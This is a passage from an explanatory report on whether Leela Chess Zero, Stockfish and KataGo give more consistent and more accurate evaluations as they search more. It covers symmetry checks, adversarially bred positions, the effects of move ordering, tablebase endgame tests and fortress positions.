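This also helps explain why the rate of large gaps falls faster than the rate of small ones. Large gaps are in the thin tail of the distribution, so when all gaps shrink by a similar factor, a much larger proportion of those above 0.25 drop below that threshold than would drop below a smaller one.

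### Agreement between overlapping searches

The recommended-move check compares two searches that overlap. Suppose Leela searches 400 nodes and spends 280 of them on the move it then recommends. The search chooses moves within a branch using only that branch's statistics, so a new search that starts after the recommended move should first examine nearly the same 280 positions and get nearly the same values from the network. (The values may differ slightly because Leela's networks usually take recent positions as input too.) Engines use this overlap during games. After each move, Braun's engine keeps the relevant branch and continues the search from there.

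A simplified calculation shows how strongly the overlap favours agreement. Let f be the share of the first search that went to the recommended move, A the average value of those positions, and B the average value of the positions that only the second search examines. With all values from the same player's point of view, the first search values the move at A, and the second at f·A + (1 − f)·B. The gap is

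(1 − f) · |A − B|.

If f is 0.7, the gap exceeds 0.25 only if the average values of the new and old positions differ by more than 0.83. If f is 0.9, they would have to differ by more than 2.5, which is impossible on a scale from −1 to +1. Larger gaps are possible in the actual experiment than in this calculation, because the value after the move is the average for the best reply rather than for all replies.

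With a forced move, the overlap is almost complete because every pass after the first goes through the only legal move. The main remaining difference is that Leela's value before the move averages over all the opponent's replies, while its value after the move reflects only the best one. In the invented example from the first section, this alone would produce a gap of 0.03 for move A, which was worth +0.33 on average and +0.3 after the best reply. A large gap after a forced move probably means that the search found a strong reply too late for the average to fully reflect it, which is a real but narrow kind of error in Leela's first value.

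As a search grows, it also tends to concentrate on its preferred move, which increases the overlap between the two searches. Some of the improvement between 100 and 3,200 nodes may therefore come from this overlap rather than more accurate values. Nobody has measured how much. A large gap still proves that at least one value is wrong, but if such gaps become ten times rarer, Leela's errors may have fallen by much less.

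### Rotated and reflected boards

Board transformations are a harder test because the network wasn't built to treat a rotated board like the original. It may give every position in the search tree a different value and policy prior, which leads the search to explore different moves. The two results then agree only if both searches correct their errors or happen to make the same ones.

Fluri and colleagues tested random positions at both 400 and 1,600 nodes, though they did not vary the number of nodes systematically for this check. The table compares the results with those for recommended moves over the same range.

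| Gap | Recommended move, 400 nodes | Recommended move, 1,600 nodes | Board transformation, 400 nodes | Board transformation, 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 19.5% | 10.5% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| Above 0.1 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.03% | <0.01% | 0.09% | 0.05% |

Searching four times as many nodes removed 62% of the gaps above 0.1 for recommended moves, but only 38% for board transformations. For gaps above 0.25, the reductions were about 70% and a third, respectively. The last figure is too imprecise to extrapolate from reliably. It reflects a fall from 0.6% to 0.4%, and because both numbers are rounded, a tenfold reduction could take anywhere from about 170 to several million times as many nodes.

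The contrast is smaller in the size of the gaps than in their frequency. Interpolating between the columns suggests that quadrupling the nodes shrank gaps of around 0.1 by a factor of about 1.3 for board transformations and 1.6 for recommended moves. The board transformations also used unusual positions, with eight pieces and no pawns. Leela learns from games that start from the normal set-up, and few of those games reach such positions, so its network may evaluate them less accurately and need more search to compensate. The overlap between searches is one plausible reason for the difference, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the choice of positions.

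The two samples may also differ in how they were tested. The 1,600-node sample had 50,000 positions and was the baseline for an experiment that tested only 180-degree rotations. If the researchers tested the baseline only with those rotations, each position had one chance to fail instead of seven. That would have lowered the failure rate even without more search, so the true benefit of the extra nodes would be even smaller.

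The researchers reported results for forced moves and mirroring only at 400 nodes. There is therefore strong evidence that more nodes make Leela more consistent on recommended moves, some evidence for board transformations, and none for forced moves or mirroring.

### Positions bred to produce failures

The experiment with 180-degree rotations used a genetic algorithm, which started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by the gap between Leela's values for the board and its rotated copy. It kept the boards with large gaps, exchanged pieces between pairs of them, and made small random changes, such as moving one piece to an empty square. It restarted with new boards after at most 20 such rounds and stopped once it had tested 50,000 positions.

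| Positions (1,600 nodes) | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling but many more large ones. The main figure of nine times as many comes from gaps above 0.75 in the first run, where the algorithm found about 45 such positions and random sampling found about five. The second run found about 100, including a position with a gap above 1, larger than any in the random sample. The exact ratio is uncertain because random sampling found so few large gaps, but all three runs of the algorithm found far more.

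At 1,600 nodes, about 1% of the bred positions had a gap above 0.25, compared with 0.6% of random positions at 400 nodes. An opponent or tester who looked for weaknesses could therefore more than cancel the benefit of quadrupling the search. The attack was also modest, since 50,000 positions are enough for only two and a half full runs of 20 rounds. The researchers did not repeat the attack with more or fewer nodes, so it is unknown whether, or how quickly, the failures it can find become rarer as the search grows.

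### Is a search of 400 nodes superhuman?

Some chess players objected that these tests handicapped Leela. The engine normally searches far more than 400 nodes, so they argued that its mistakes at such a low setting reveal little about a superhuman engine. One player ran a similar version of Leela on a mirrored pair from the study, and after about 12,000 nodes it evaluated the same idea as clearly winning on both boards.

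In reply, the researchers pointed to a strength test by Marco Meloni (2021), *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*. Meloni ran more than 110,000 games between engines with fixed numbers of nodes. To link the results to human ratings, he included Fruit, an older engine rated 2830 on a list calibrated with games against people. Leela scored above 2200 Elo with one node and around 3000 with 100 nodes. No human has reached 2900. The player who had raised the objection later accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes.

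Other results mostly support this, though they show that the threshold depends on the network. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used a small Leela network with 1,500 nodes in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* and estimated its strength at about 3050 using Meloni's scale. Braun's engine reached only about 2460 on a similar benchmark with 100 nodes and 2930 with 1,000. All these ratings come from games between engines, so they correspond only approximately to human ratings.

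The reply answers the charge that the tested engine was weak, but it doesn't show how Leela behaves at the settings people use for serious analysis. The inconsistency that disappeared at 12,000 nodes fits the measured trend, since most large gaps should disappear with enough search. However, a single pair of positions can't show how many remain.

### Newer networks and larger searches

Leela's networks have improved since 2023. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer design that added more than 100 Elo to the full engine. Without any search, the new network solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 82.1% for an older network of similar size. A better network should start with fewer contradictions, but it is not known whether more nodes then remove them faster or slower. No published study appears to have repeated the four checks on these networks.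 *Beyond Accuracy* applies similar symmetry tests, but to language models.

The closest later evidence concerns errors, not inconsistencies. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a transformer network for Leela on puzzles with one clearly winning line. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. With one node, Leela plays the network's first choice, so it fails all of them. It found the right move in 53.7% of them with 8 nodes, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048.

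Between 128 and 2,048 nodes, the share of unsolved puzzles fell from 8.0% to 0.9%. At that rate, a log-log slope of about −0.79, a tenfold reduction would take about 19 times the nodes, close to the factor of 17 for gaps above 0.25 in the recommended-move check. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the networks, positions and measures all differ. Still, the puzzle results suggest that overlapping searches aren't the only cause of the slow, steady decline, because the puzzles' correct answers were known in advance.

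These puzzles were also favourable to search. In the median puzzle, the network gave the right move a prior of about 16%, far above the tiny priors that cause a search to neglect a move. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move with the highest prior. In those puzzles, search needed to look only one ply ahead to find evidence against the network's first choice.

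Even so, Leela failed to solve 71 of the puzzles at any setting up to 2,048 nodes. Slightly more were unsolved at 2,048 nodes, because in a few cases a smaller search found the right move and the largest one did not. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the longer search that Leela uses to generate training data, which typically stopped after about 860 visits. It missed the solution in 49 puzzles. In most of these, the network evaluated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search rarely visited it.

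An older version of Leela had the same difficulty even with a much larger search. In *Chess AI* (2021), it searched a hard puzzle for 60 million nodes without finding the forced checkmate. It spent 7.4% of those nodes, or about 4.4 million, on the winning first move. When the researchers played that move on the board, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes. If the move's share had stayed at 7.4%, the original search would have needed about 74 million nodes to spend that many on it.

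The recommended-move check could easily miss this failure. It plays Leela's recommended move and tests whether the value changes, so it never tries a winning move that Leela neglects.

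## Do Stockfish's inconsistencies vanish at greater depth?

Stockfish also gives equivalent positions different values. In positions from real games, most of these differences disappear as the engine searches deeper, but they don't shrink steadily. Two values may match at one depth, differ by more than a pawn at the next, and match again later. Much of the difference comes from the order in which Stockfish lists its moves, so the search can create an inconsistency even when the evaluator gives both positions the same value.

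### The tests at depth 10

*Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Méndez and colleagues, 2023) compared Stockfish's evaluations of pairs of related positions. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the study used more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation tested. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with the original code and data, then changed the search depth, the positions and the engine version.

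The original study ran Stockfish 15 at depth 10 on a mixture of random positions, endgames, checkmate problems and positions from real games. It tested four kinds of relation:

- Colour swap: White and Black exchange set-ups, as in the mirroring check on Leela.
- Reflection: the board is flipped from left to right or, if there are no pawns, along a diagonal.
- Recommended move: the value should stay about the same after the engine's preferred move.
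- Better piece: replacing a rook with a queen, for example, should not lower that side's value, apart from rare cases such as stalemate.

Stockfish gives values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. After allowing for any change of side, two values x and y violate a relation only if they are too far apart in both absolute and relative terms:

|x − y| > ε and |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ

The relative condition exempts most positions that are clearly won either way. Values of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns have a relative difference of about 0.05, while values of 50 and 150, which are also 100 centipawns apart, have a relative difference of 0.5.

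Martin and colleagues reran the original experiment and got figures close to the original ones. Stockfish violated the colour-swap relation in about 31% of positions when the tolerances were ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, and in about 10% at the loosest tolerances, ε = 100 and δ = 0.5. Individual cases near a tolerance limit were less stable. In one world championship game, Méndez and colleagues had found four violations, but the rerun found one, and Stockfish 16 produced none.

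### Deeper searches

Depth 10 is very shallow for Stockfish. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters, and all considered depth 10 insufficient. One tries to reach at least depth 30 when analysing, and another rarely uses less than 25.

The researchers expected deeper searches to reduce the violations, but whether they did depended on the positions. The table shows the average change in the violation rate, in percentage points, across all combinations of tolerances.

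| Positions (Stockfish 15) | Depth | Colour swap | Left–right reflection | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 15 and 20, compared with 10 | +6.9 | −1.9 | +5.9 |
| Real games only | 20, compared with 10 | −7.7 | −6.9 | −7.2 |

Checkmates may explain part of the increase in the original mixture. A search to depth 20 finds many mates that a search to depth 10 misses, and it may find one on the original board but not on the transformed one. The two evaluations, which agreed at depth 10 because both searches missed the mate, then differ enormously. In a later experiment on random positions, this happened in more than 3% of cases at depth 20. But checkmates don't explain why violations for reflections fell slightly on the original mixture.

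The original data contained about 600 positions from real games. At depth 10, these had more small violations than the full data set but far fewer large ones, about 1% compared with 10% at the loosest tolerances. Martin and colleagues also took 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, played by people ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, Stockfish violated the left–right relation in 3.4% of these positions on average, and in almost none when the absolute tolerance was above 30 centipawns.

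They then ran 200 of the real-game positions without a depth limit for up to 15 minutes each. In every run, they saw no more violations beyond some depth. The abstract extends this finding to "any given position", which is more than the experiment can support. Every finite run has a last violation, so the result shows only that the two values agreed at the end of each run. That agreement is more convincing if the engine completed many depths after the last violation, but the article doesn't report how many it completed for the sample.

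### A position that agrees, disagrees and agrees again

A position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games shows why the length of the final agreement matters. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 valued it at +0.66 pawns, a slight advantage for White. Swapping the colours should have changed the value to −0.66, the same advantage for Black, but Stockfish gave −2.17, a decisive advantage. The gap is 1.51 pawns and the relative difference is 1.51/2.83, or 0.53, so the pair fails even the loosest tolerances.

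Martin and colleagues tracked both values up to depth 30, with medium tolerances of ε = 25 and δ = 0.25:

| Depth | Do the values agree? |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 9 | Yes |
| 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11 | No |
| 12 to 19 | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | No |
| 21, 23 | Yes |
| 25 to 30 | Yes |

Depth 20 produced one of the largest gaps after eight agreements in a row, so a tester who stopped at depth 19 might have wrongly concluded that the inconsistency was gone. The final run of agreement covers only six depths, from 25 to 30, so a later disagreement would not be surprising. No single depth is best for finding violations, because the pattern differs from one position to another.

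Chess engines have long switched their preferred move as they search deeper. Heinz (1999) repeated an experiment on the program Crafty with his own program, DarkThought. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, both programs still found a new best move in about 16% of searches on average, and neither showed a clear trend towards fewer changes at greater depth. Between 30% and 50% of the new moves were ones the program had never ranked first before. If a search finds such a move at depth 20 on one board and at depth 21 on its mirror image, the two values may disagree only at depth 20.

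### How the order of moves changes the value

Stockfish has to list the legal moves in a position before it can search them. The order of the list depends on where the pieces stand, so the moves on a reflected board don't appear in the corresponding order. Suppose White can advance the c-pawn or the f-pawn, and the engine lists the c-pawn's move first. A left–right reflection turns the c-pawn into an f-pawn and vice versa. The engine again lists the c-pawn's move first, but this move corresponds to the f-pawn's move on the original board, which was listed second.

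In plain alpha-beta search, the order affects only the amount of work, not the answer. But Stockfish also shortens the search of moves that come late in the list, because they rarely turn out to be best, and this makes the value depend on the order. A simplified case, with invented numbers, shows how:

1. On the original board, Stockfish searches the c-pawn's move to full depth and values it at +0.2.
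2. It then searches the f-pawn's move less deeply. The move is really worth +0.9, but the shorter search sees only +0.1. As this is below +0.2, Stockfish drops the move and reports +0.2.
3. On the reflected board, the stronger move comes first. Stockfish searches it to full depth and finds +0.9. The other move can't beat that, so Stockfish reports +0.9.
4. Stockfish repeats the search one depth at a time. Eventually even the shorter search on the original board is deep enough to find the +0.9, and the two values agree.

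A new disagreement can arise in the same way at greater depth if only one of the two searches reaches another hidden resource. Stockfish also uses results from earlier rounds to decide which moves to try first, so a small initial difference can lead the two searches to explore different lines.

Engine programmers knew about this problem before the tests on Stockfish. The Chess Programming Wiki advises them to look for bugs by checking that an engine's values before any search stay the same after a colour swap. It warns that values after a search may differ because the move ordering may differ. In *Position flipping*, a programmer posting as bob describes a similar test, also without search, in which the values for four versions of a position must match.

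### The sorting experiment

Martin and colleagues tested whether move order explained the inconsistencies by editing the part of Stockfish that generates moves. One version sorted the legal moves by their numerical codes, and another sorted them by the codes of their mirror images. Running the first version on a position and the second on its mirrored copy gave both searches the same moves in the same order. If the values had differed before and now matched exactly, the researchers attributed the difference to move order.

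The experiment covered colour swaps and left–right reflections, with similar results. The table shows the results for colour swaps. Castling rights can make a reflected position unequal to the original, but the Lichess positions had none.

| Positions | Depth | Median difference (pawns) | Mean difference (pawns) | Differences that matching the order removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 0.10 | 3.23 | 95.4% |
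| Random | 20 | 0 | 3.66 | 10.0% |
| Lichess | 10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 64.5% |
| Lichess | 20 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.9% |

The results at depth 10 fit the explanation very well. The high share of exact matches also indicates that, for most of these pairs, the evaluator was consistent and the search introduced the disagreement. If Stockfish's network gave mirrored positions different values, two searches of thousands of positions would hardly ever end in exactly the same number. Leela's board transformations are different because the network itself may value the two boards differently, and the search has to correct the difference.

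At depth 20, matching the order removed only one in ten differences for random positions and one in twenty for Lichess positions. When Martin and colleagues counted any remaining difference below 0.4 pawns as a match, the share removed rose to about half for both sets. This increase is hard to interpret for the Lichess positions, because half of them already differed by no more than 0.06 pawns before the order was matched.

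Something other than the initial order must therefore make the searches differ at depth 20. One candidate is the table where Stockfish stores earlier results. The table is limited in size, and the engine uses the squares the pieces occupy to compute where to store each result. Two mirrored searches may therefore overwrite different results even if they examine their moves in the same order. In a larger search, these differences have more chances to affect the outcome. Martin and colleagues did not test this possibility.

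The median and the mean move in opposite directions because of checkmates. When Stockfish finds a mate on only one of the two boards, the difference counts as 100 pawns or more. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions at depth 20, enough to account for most of each mean. Matching the order reduced these differences to less than 0.4 pawns in about 45% of the random cases and 60% of the Lichess cases. Many of the rest seem to be completely won positions, where a value of +15 and a forced mate lead to the same result.

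### Is it a feature or a bug?

Martin and colleagues conclude that the inconsistencies result from how modern engines search and are not a bug, since the code does what its programmers intended. Without information about the moves, any initial move order is as good as another. Programmers could make the order independent of reflections, but this would slow the engine down without making it play better. The researchers also argue that an engine should be judged on its final value, not on what it reports at a shallow depth.

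This account of the code is convincing, at least for depth 10, but it doesn't make the values right. When Stockfish gave the Carlsen position and its colour-swapped copy advantages of 0.66 and 2.17 pawns, at least one value was off by 0.75 pawns or more, whatever the cause. A player who stopped the analysis at depth 20 would have seen one of these values with no warning that it depended on an arbitrary list. Depth 20 isn't unusually shallow, since one interviewed player described using Chess.com's analysis tool at depth 18.

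The proposed repair would also hide the error without correcting it. In the pawn example, making both searches try the weaker move first would produce +0.2 on both boards. The engine would pass the check but still miss the move worth +0.9. The disagreement is useful to a user because it shows that the value depends on an arbitrary choice and that the position probably needs a deeper search.

Martin and colleagues also write that they found no realistic positions with discrepancies at large depths. This fits their 200 long runs, but it can be true only if depth 20 doesn't count as large, because the Carlsen position and the one-sided mates in the Lichess games are discrepancies at that depth.

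### More nodes with a weaker evaluator

Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 with the four checks they had used on Leela, limiting the search by nodes instead of depth. That release still had two evaluators, one handcrafted and one neural, so they could compare the effect of more search with that of a better evaluator. They ran Stockfish with each evaluator, using enough nodes to match Leela's playing strength, then repeated the handcrafted run with the neural evaluator's smaller node count.

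| Gaps above 0.25 | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Handcrafted, 81,000 nodes | Handcrafted, about 4.1 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Board transformation | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |

The neural version evaluated 400,000 positions for each check except board transformations, which had 200,000. The handcrafted version evaluated 200,000 per check with the large search. With the small search, it evaluated 100,000 per check, or 50,000 for board transformations. Even the smallest sample is large enough to estimate these rates, since 12.4% of 50,000 is about 6,200 failures. The unequal sizes would matter only if the smaller samples contained different kinds of positions.

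More nodes made the handcrafted version more consistent on every check. Gaps above 0.25 became about ten times rarer for board transformations and about three times rarer for the other checks. If the rates follow a straight line on logarithmic scales, as Leela's did, a tenfold reduction takes about 50 times as many nodes for board transformations and between 2,000 and 8,000 times as many for the others. The appendix also gives a different figure for the larger search, 1.4 million nodes, which lowers these estimates to about 17 times as many for board transformations and between 250 and 660 times as many for the others. Two node counts are too few to show whether the line is straight.

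For the recommended-move check, even the lowest of these estimates is far above the factor of 17 calculated for Leela. But the two engines' gaps are not directly comparable, because Fluri and colleagues converted Stockfish's centipawns to Leela's scale using Stockfish's own estimates of winning chances, which reach 100% well before the engine has found a forced mate. The conversion inflates Stockfish's gaps and may also change how quickly they cross a given threshold.

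Playing strength is a poor guide to consistency. At equal strength, the weaker evaluator with more nodes was more consistent than the neural network on all four checks for gaps above 0.25. For gaps above 0.05, it was more consistent on three checks but failed the forced-move check more often, in 15.6% of positions compared with 11.1%.

The handcrafted version lost this advantage when both versions searched the same number of nodes. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluator. The results for position mirroring support this interpretation, since the two evaluators had almost the same failure rate at 81,000 nodes. We would expect this if mirroring failures come mainly from the order of moves, which does not depend on the evaluator.

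The results for board transformations fit that conclusion less well. With 81,000 nodes, the handcrafted evaluator produced more than three times as many large gaps as the neural network. Some of its features, such as king safety, may treat the two ends of the board differently, so that a rotation changes both the evaluator's values and the order of moves, and the search has to overcome both differences. The sorting experiment did not cover rotations, and Fluri and colleagues did not run the neural network with 4.1 million nodes, so it is unknown how much the extra search would have helped the neural network.

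Both searches were also small by Stockfish's standards. An older version searched 70 million positions per second in its match against AlphaZero, and at that speed 4.1 million nodes take about 0.06 seconds. This may be why Fluri and colleagues found large colour-swap gaps in 4.7% of positions from master games, while Martin and colleagues found few large violations in real games at depth 20.

### Later versions of Stockfish

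Martin and colleagues repeated their tests with Stockfish 16. On the original mixture at depth 10, version 16's violation rate was 3.7 percentage points lower than version 15's for colour swaps and 0.9 points lower for reflections. At depth 20, it was 5.2 points lower for reflections. On positions from real games, the two versions behaved similarly.

*Beyond Accuracy* used Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10 as a reference for testing language models. Its researchers kept a rotated or reflected pair only if Stockfish's two values were within 80 centipawns of each other and its estimated winning chances within five percentage points. They evidently still considered disagreement a problem, but they don't report how many pairs the filter removed. Version 16.1 no longer has the handcrafted evaluator, so nobody can repeat Fluri and colleagues' comparison of the two evaluators on a current version.

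In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, Barthelemy (2025) used Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate the 960 starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, at several depths. The study did not compare mirrored copies. The highest evaluation was +5.89 pawns at depth 10, about +1.16 at depth 15, and +0.81 at depth 30. Some of this decline is to be expected, because the highest of 960 values tends to have a large error, which a deeper search then corrects.

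The value of the position rated highest at depth 30 fell from +0.81 to about +0.5 at depth 40, so values had not settled even at these depths. Two values that far apart would still pass the medium tolerances used for the Carlsen position, because their relative difference, 0.31/1.31, is just under 0.25. So even beyond the depth where Martin and colleagues report that violations stop, the two values being compared may still differ by a third of a pawn.

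No published study appears to have tested Stockfish 17 to 19 on mirrored positions. Stockfish 19 has a new network architecture and gains up to 44 Elo over version 18, but a stronger network alone would not remove inconsistencies caused by the order in which the engine searches moves. Current versions probably still evaluate mirrored positions differently at some depths, unless the developers have changed how the engine orders and shortens its searches for symmetric positions. Such a change would slow the engine without making it stronger.

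## Does more search make chess moves correct as well as consistent?

Leela's and Stockfish's values agree more often as the engines search more, but two values can agree because they share the same error. To test whether search also makes an engine more accurate, researchers need positions with known results, which endgame tablebases provide. In these positions, Leela's moves become more accurate with more nodes, at a rate comparable to the decline in its contradictions. But more search also replaces some correct moves with mistakes, and in positions called fortresses, an engine's value can stay wrong even when it searches far deeper.

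### What a tablebase can test

Programmers build a tablebase backwards from the end of the game, a method that *Learning to Play* (2026) calls retrograde analysis. They start with every checkmate that a given set of pieces allows. A position is won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until they settle no more positions, and the rest are draws. The program uses no evaluator, so the results contain no estimates.

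Even the world's best players make mistakes in positions with few pieces, according to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016). Unlike a symmetry check, a tablebase test identifies the wrong move and catches an engine that makes the same mistake on two mirrored boards.

However, the test counts any move that keeps the win as correct, so an engine could score perfectly by moving its pieces back and forth. In a real game, the opponent could claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The widely used Syzygy tablebases account for this rule. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, they give the quickest route to a winning capture, pawn move or mate, which isn't always the fastest way to mate.

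Deeper search kept an older chess engine from winning some won endgames. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, had a 2006 version of Rybka play 100 endgames with king and rook against a lone king. It won every game when searching 2 plies, but when searching 10 plies it failed to win 19 of them within the 50-move limit. From 4 plies on, it gave all the won positions the same value, +4.92, so its evaluations did not favor moves that made progress. Later versions no longer did this.

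### Leela's mistakes with more nodes

In the master's thesis *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) used tablebases to check the moves Leela chose at 0 (the policy alone), 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) published part of the work in a paper with the same title. They used only positions in which the legal moves lead to at least two different results, so that a wrong move was possible.

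The tests covered all such positions in three endgames with three pieces and six with four, counting kings. For five pieces, Haque took a random 1% of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, and about 831,000 remained after the same filter. The strong network was the best of its series up to May 2021. The weak one had received only 60 training updates after starting from random play.

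| Positions | Network | No search | 400 nodes | 800 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces (20.6 million) | Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.56% | 0.39% |
| Four pieces (20.6 million) | Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces (831,000) | Strong | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

In the four-piece endgames, the strong network made 47,581 mistakes without search, 714 with 400 nodes and 89 with 1,600. In the easier three-piece endgames, even the weak network played all 54,031 positions correctly with 800 nodes.

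The mistake rates fall steadily between 400 and 1,600 nodes. Each doubling of nodes divides the mistakes by about 2.8 for the strong network with four pieces, 1.8 with five pieces, and 1.5 for the weak network. If these trends continued, cutting mistakes tenfold would take about 5, 17 and 65 times as many nodes, respectively. The 17-fold figure equals the estimate for Leela's larger gaps in the recommended-move check. As with the puzzles, the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the falling number of contradictions reflects a real gain in accuracy.

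The network matters at least as much as the search. Across all four-piece positions, the strong network without search made 47,581 mistakes, fewer than the 79,991 made by the weak network with 1,600 nodes. The weak network also improved less with each doubling of nodes, probably because its value estimates were a poorer guide for the search.

Search also seems to become less effective as pieces are added. The strong network's error rate without search was 8 times higher in the five-piece endgame than in the four-piece endgames, but its error rate with a 1,600-node search was 65 times higher. This comparison uses only one five-piece endgame, which Haque chose partly because it contains difficult positions. Still, full chess positions have up to 32 pieces, so the tiny error rates in the table are weak evidence of how accurate search is in the middlegame.

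For each position, Haque also recorded the number of plies to mate or, in a drawn position, the length of the longest mate that a losing move would allow. With queen against rook, searching 400 nodes corrected every mistake where this distance was short, but a few short-distance mistakes remained in some other endgames. A long distance didn't always lead to a mistake. In the longest win of the five-piece endgame, 131 plies from mate, Leela chose a winning move both with and without search.

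### When search replaces a right move with a wrong one

Search sometimes replaced the policy's correct move with a wrong one. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the strong network's policy was right but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes were all wrong. These are about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 nodes. The five-piece sample contained another 27 such positions, about 12% of its remaining mistakes. Search still corrected more than 15,000 of the policy's mistakes in that sample.

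One of the 19 positions is a race between two pawns. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the white pawn two squares wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The network evaluates the position after either move as nearly level, at 0.11 and 0.15 respectively. In the winning line, both pawns become queens, and White then gives three checks. The last check forces Black's king to move, and White captures Black's queen behind it.

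The network's value jumps to 0.99, indicating a win, only after the third check, 15 plies from the start. Until the search reaches that point, almost all the values it averages for the winning move are close to a draw. The average for that move rises sharply at about 2,200 nodes, and Leela plays it from about 2,700 nodes on.

Haque argues that the policy prior loses influence as the search grows, so the choice of move comes to depend on the averages of the network's value estimates. If those estimates are wrong throughout the branch after the right move, the search picks a different move even though the policy favored the right one.

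The policy and value outputs can disagree because they have different training targets. The policy learns to match the moves that searches preferred during training, and the value learns to predict the results of training games. If Leela often failed to win a certain kind of won position, a value near zero would predict its results well but would not match the result of perfect play.

In some of these cases, the policy may have been lucky. In the pawn race, it gave the winning move a prior of 35.6% and the drawing move 34.8%. In another example, where only the 400-node search went wrong, the priors were 7.3% and 7.0%. Among more than 20 million positions, the policy will rank the right move first in some near-ties by chance, so these cases don't always mean that search overrode something the policy had learned.

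The worst example comes from the five-piece endgame. Leela chose a winning rook move for the first 36 nodes, then drawing moves until it had searched 80,187 nodes, when it switched to a different winning move. Haque calls this a local case of lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. Leela would have chosen a wrong move in tests at 400, 800, 1,600 and even 50,000 nodes.

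Haque, Wei and Müller note that a deep enough search overcame such errors in the endgames they analysed. But they searched only a few positions beyond 1,600 nodes, so it is unknown how many of the others would also have needed tens of thousands.

### Stockfish and KataGo

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) applied the same test to Stockfish, but they compared only no search with a search of 400 nodes. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.6% to 9.6% of cases across four sets of four-piece positions, and Leela in 0.2% to 4.6%. With 400 nodes, both engines made far fewer mistakes and the difference between them narrowed.

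These results are weak evidence of how Stockfish plays in normal use, because 400 nodes is a very small search for it. Sadmine and colleagues also limited it to a rating of 2850. Haque notes that Stockfish's lower skill levels sometimes choose weaker moves on purpose, so the limit may have caused some of the mistakes.

More search helped less reliably in Go. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the engine on endgames made up of independent fights, which an exact solver can handle. The hardest set has 22 problems, which White wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network solved 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. As the number of visits was doubled ten times, to 102,400, the success rate rose at first but then declined. A weak network improved more steadily but reached only about 60%.

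The decline is weak evidence that search does harm, because each of the 22 problems changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. But it does show that a thousand times more search didn't reliably help. In one problem, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It gave both winning and losing moves high values, which left little basis for choosing between them. Husna and Müller suspect that in several of these endgames, KataGo finds the right move largely by chance.

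The difference between the games probably comes from how soon a mistake has visible consequences. In a chess endgame, a wrong move often leads to a lost piece or a new queen soon enough for the search to reach it. In these Go problems, a mistake may lose a single point, and that loss may not be certain until the last fights are over. Some solutions are more than 60 moves long.

### A value that settles on the wrong answer

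A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break, however large its advantage in material. Guid and Bratko describe one from *Dvoretsky's Endgame Manual* in which White has a queen against a bishop. White's pieces can move freely but cannot get past the black pawns, so the game is a draw. Rybka nevertheless put White between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns ahead at every depth from 2 to 20 plies, and its evaluation came no closer to zero, the value of a draw, as it searched deeper.

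The search doesn't correct this value because White keeps the queen in every line it examines, so the evaluator rates the final positions about the same. The 50-move rule would reveal the draw, but only after 100 plies, which is deeper than the search reaches. A consistency check would probably miss the error too, since the value should stay about the same after the recommended move, and the evaluator is likely to overrate White on a mirrored board as well.

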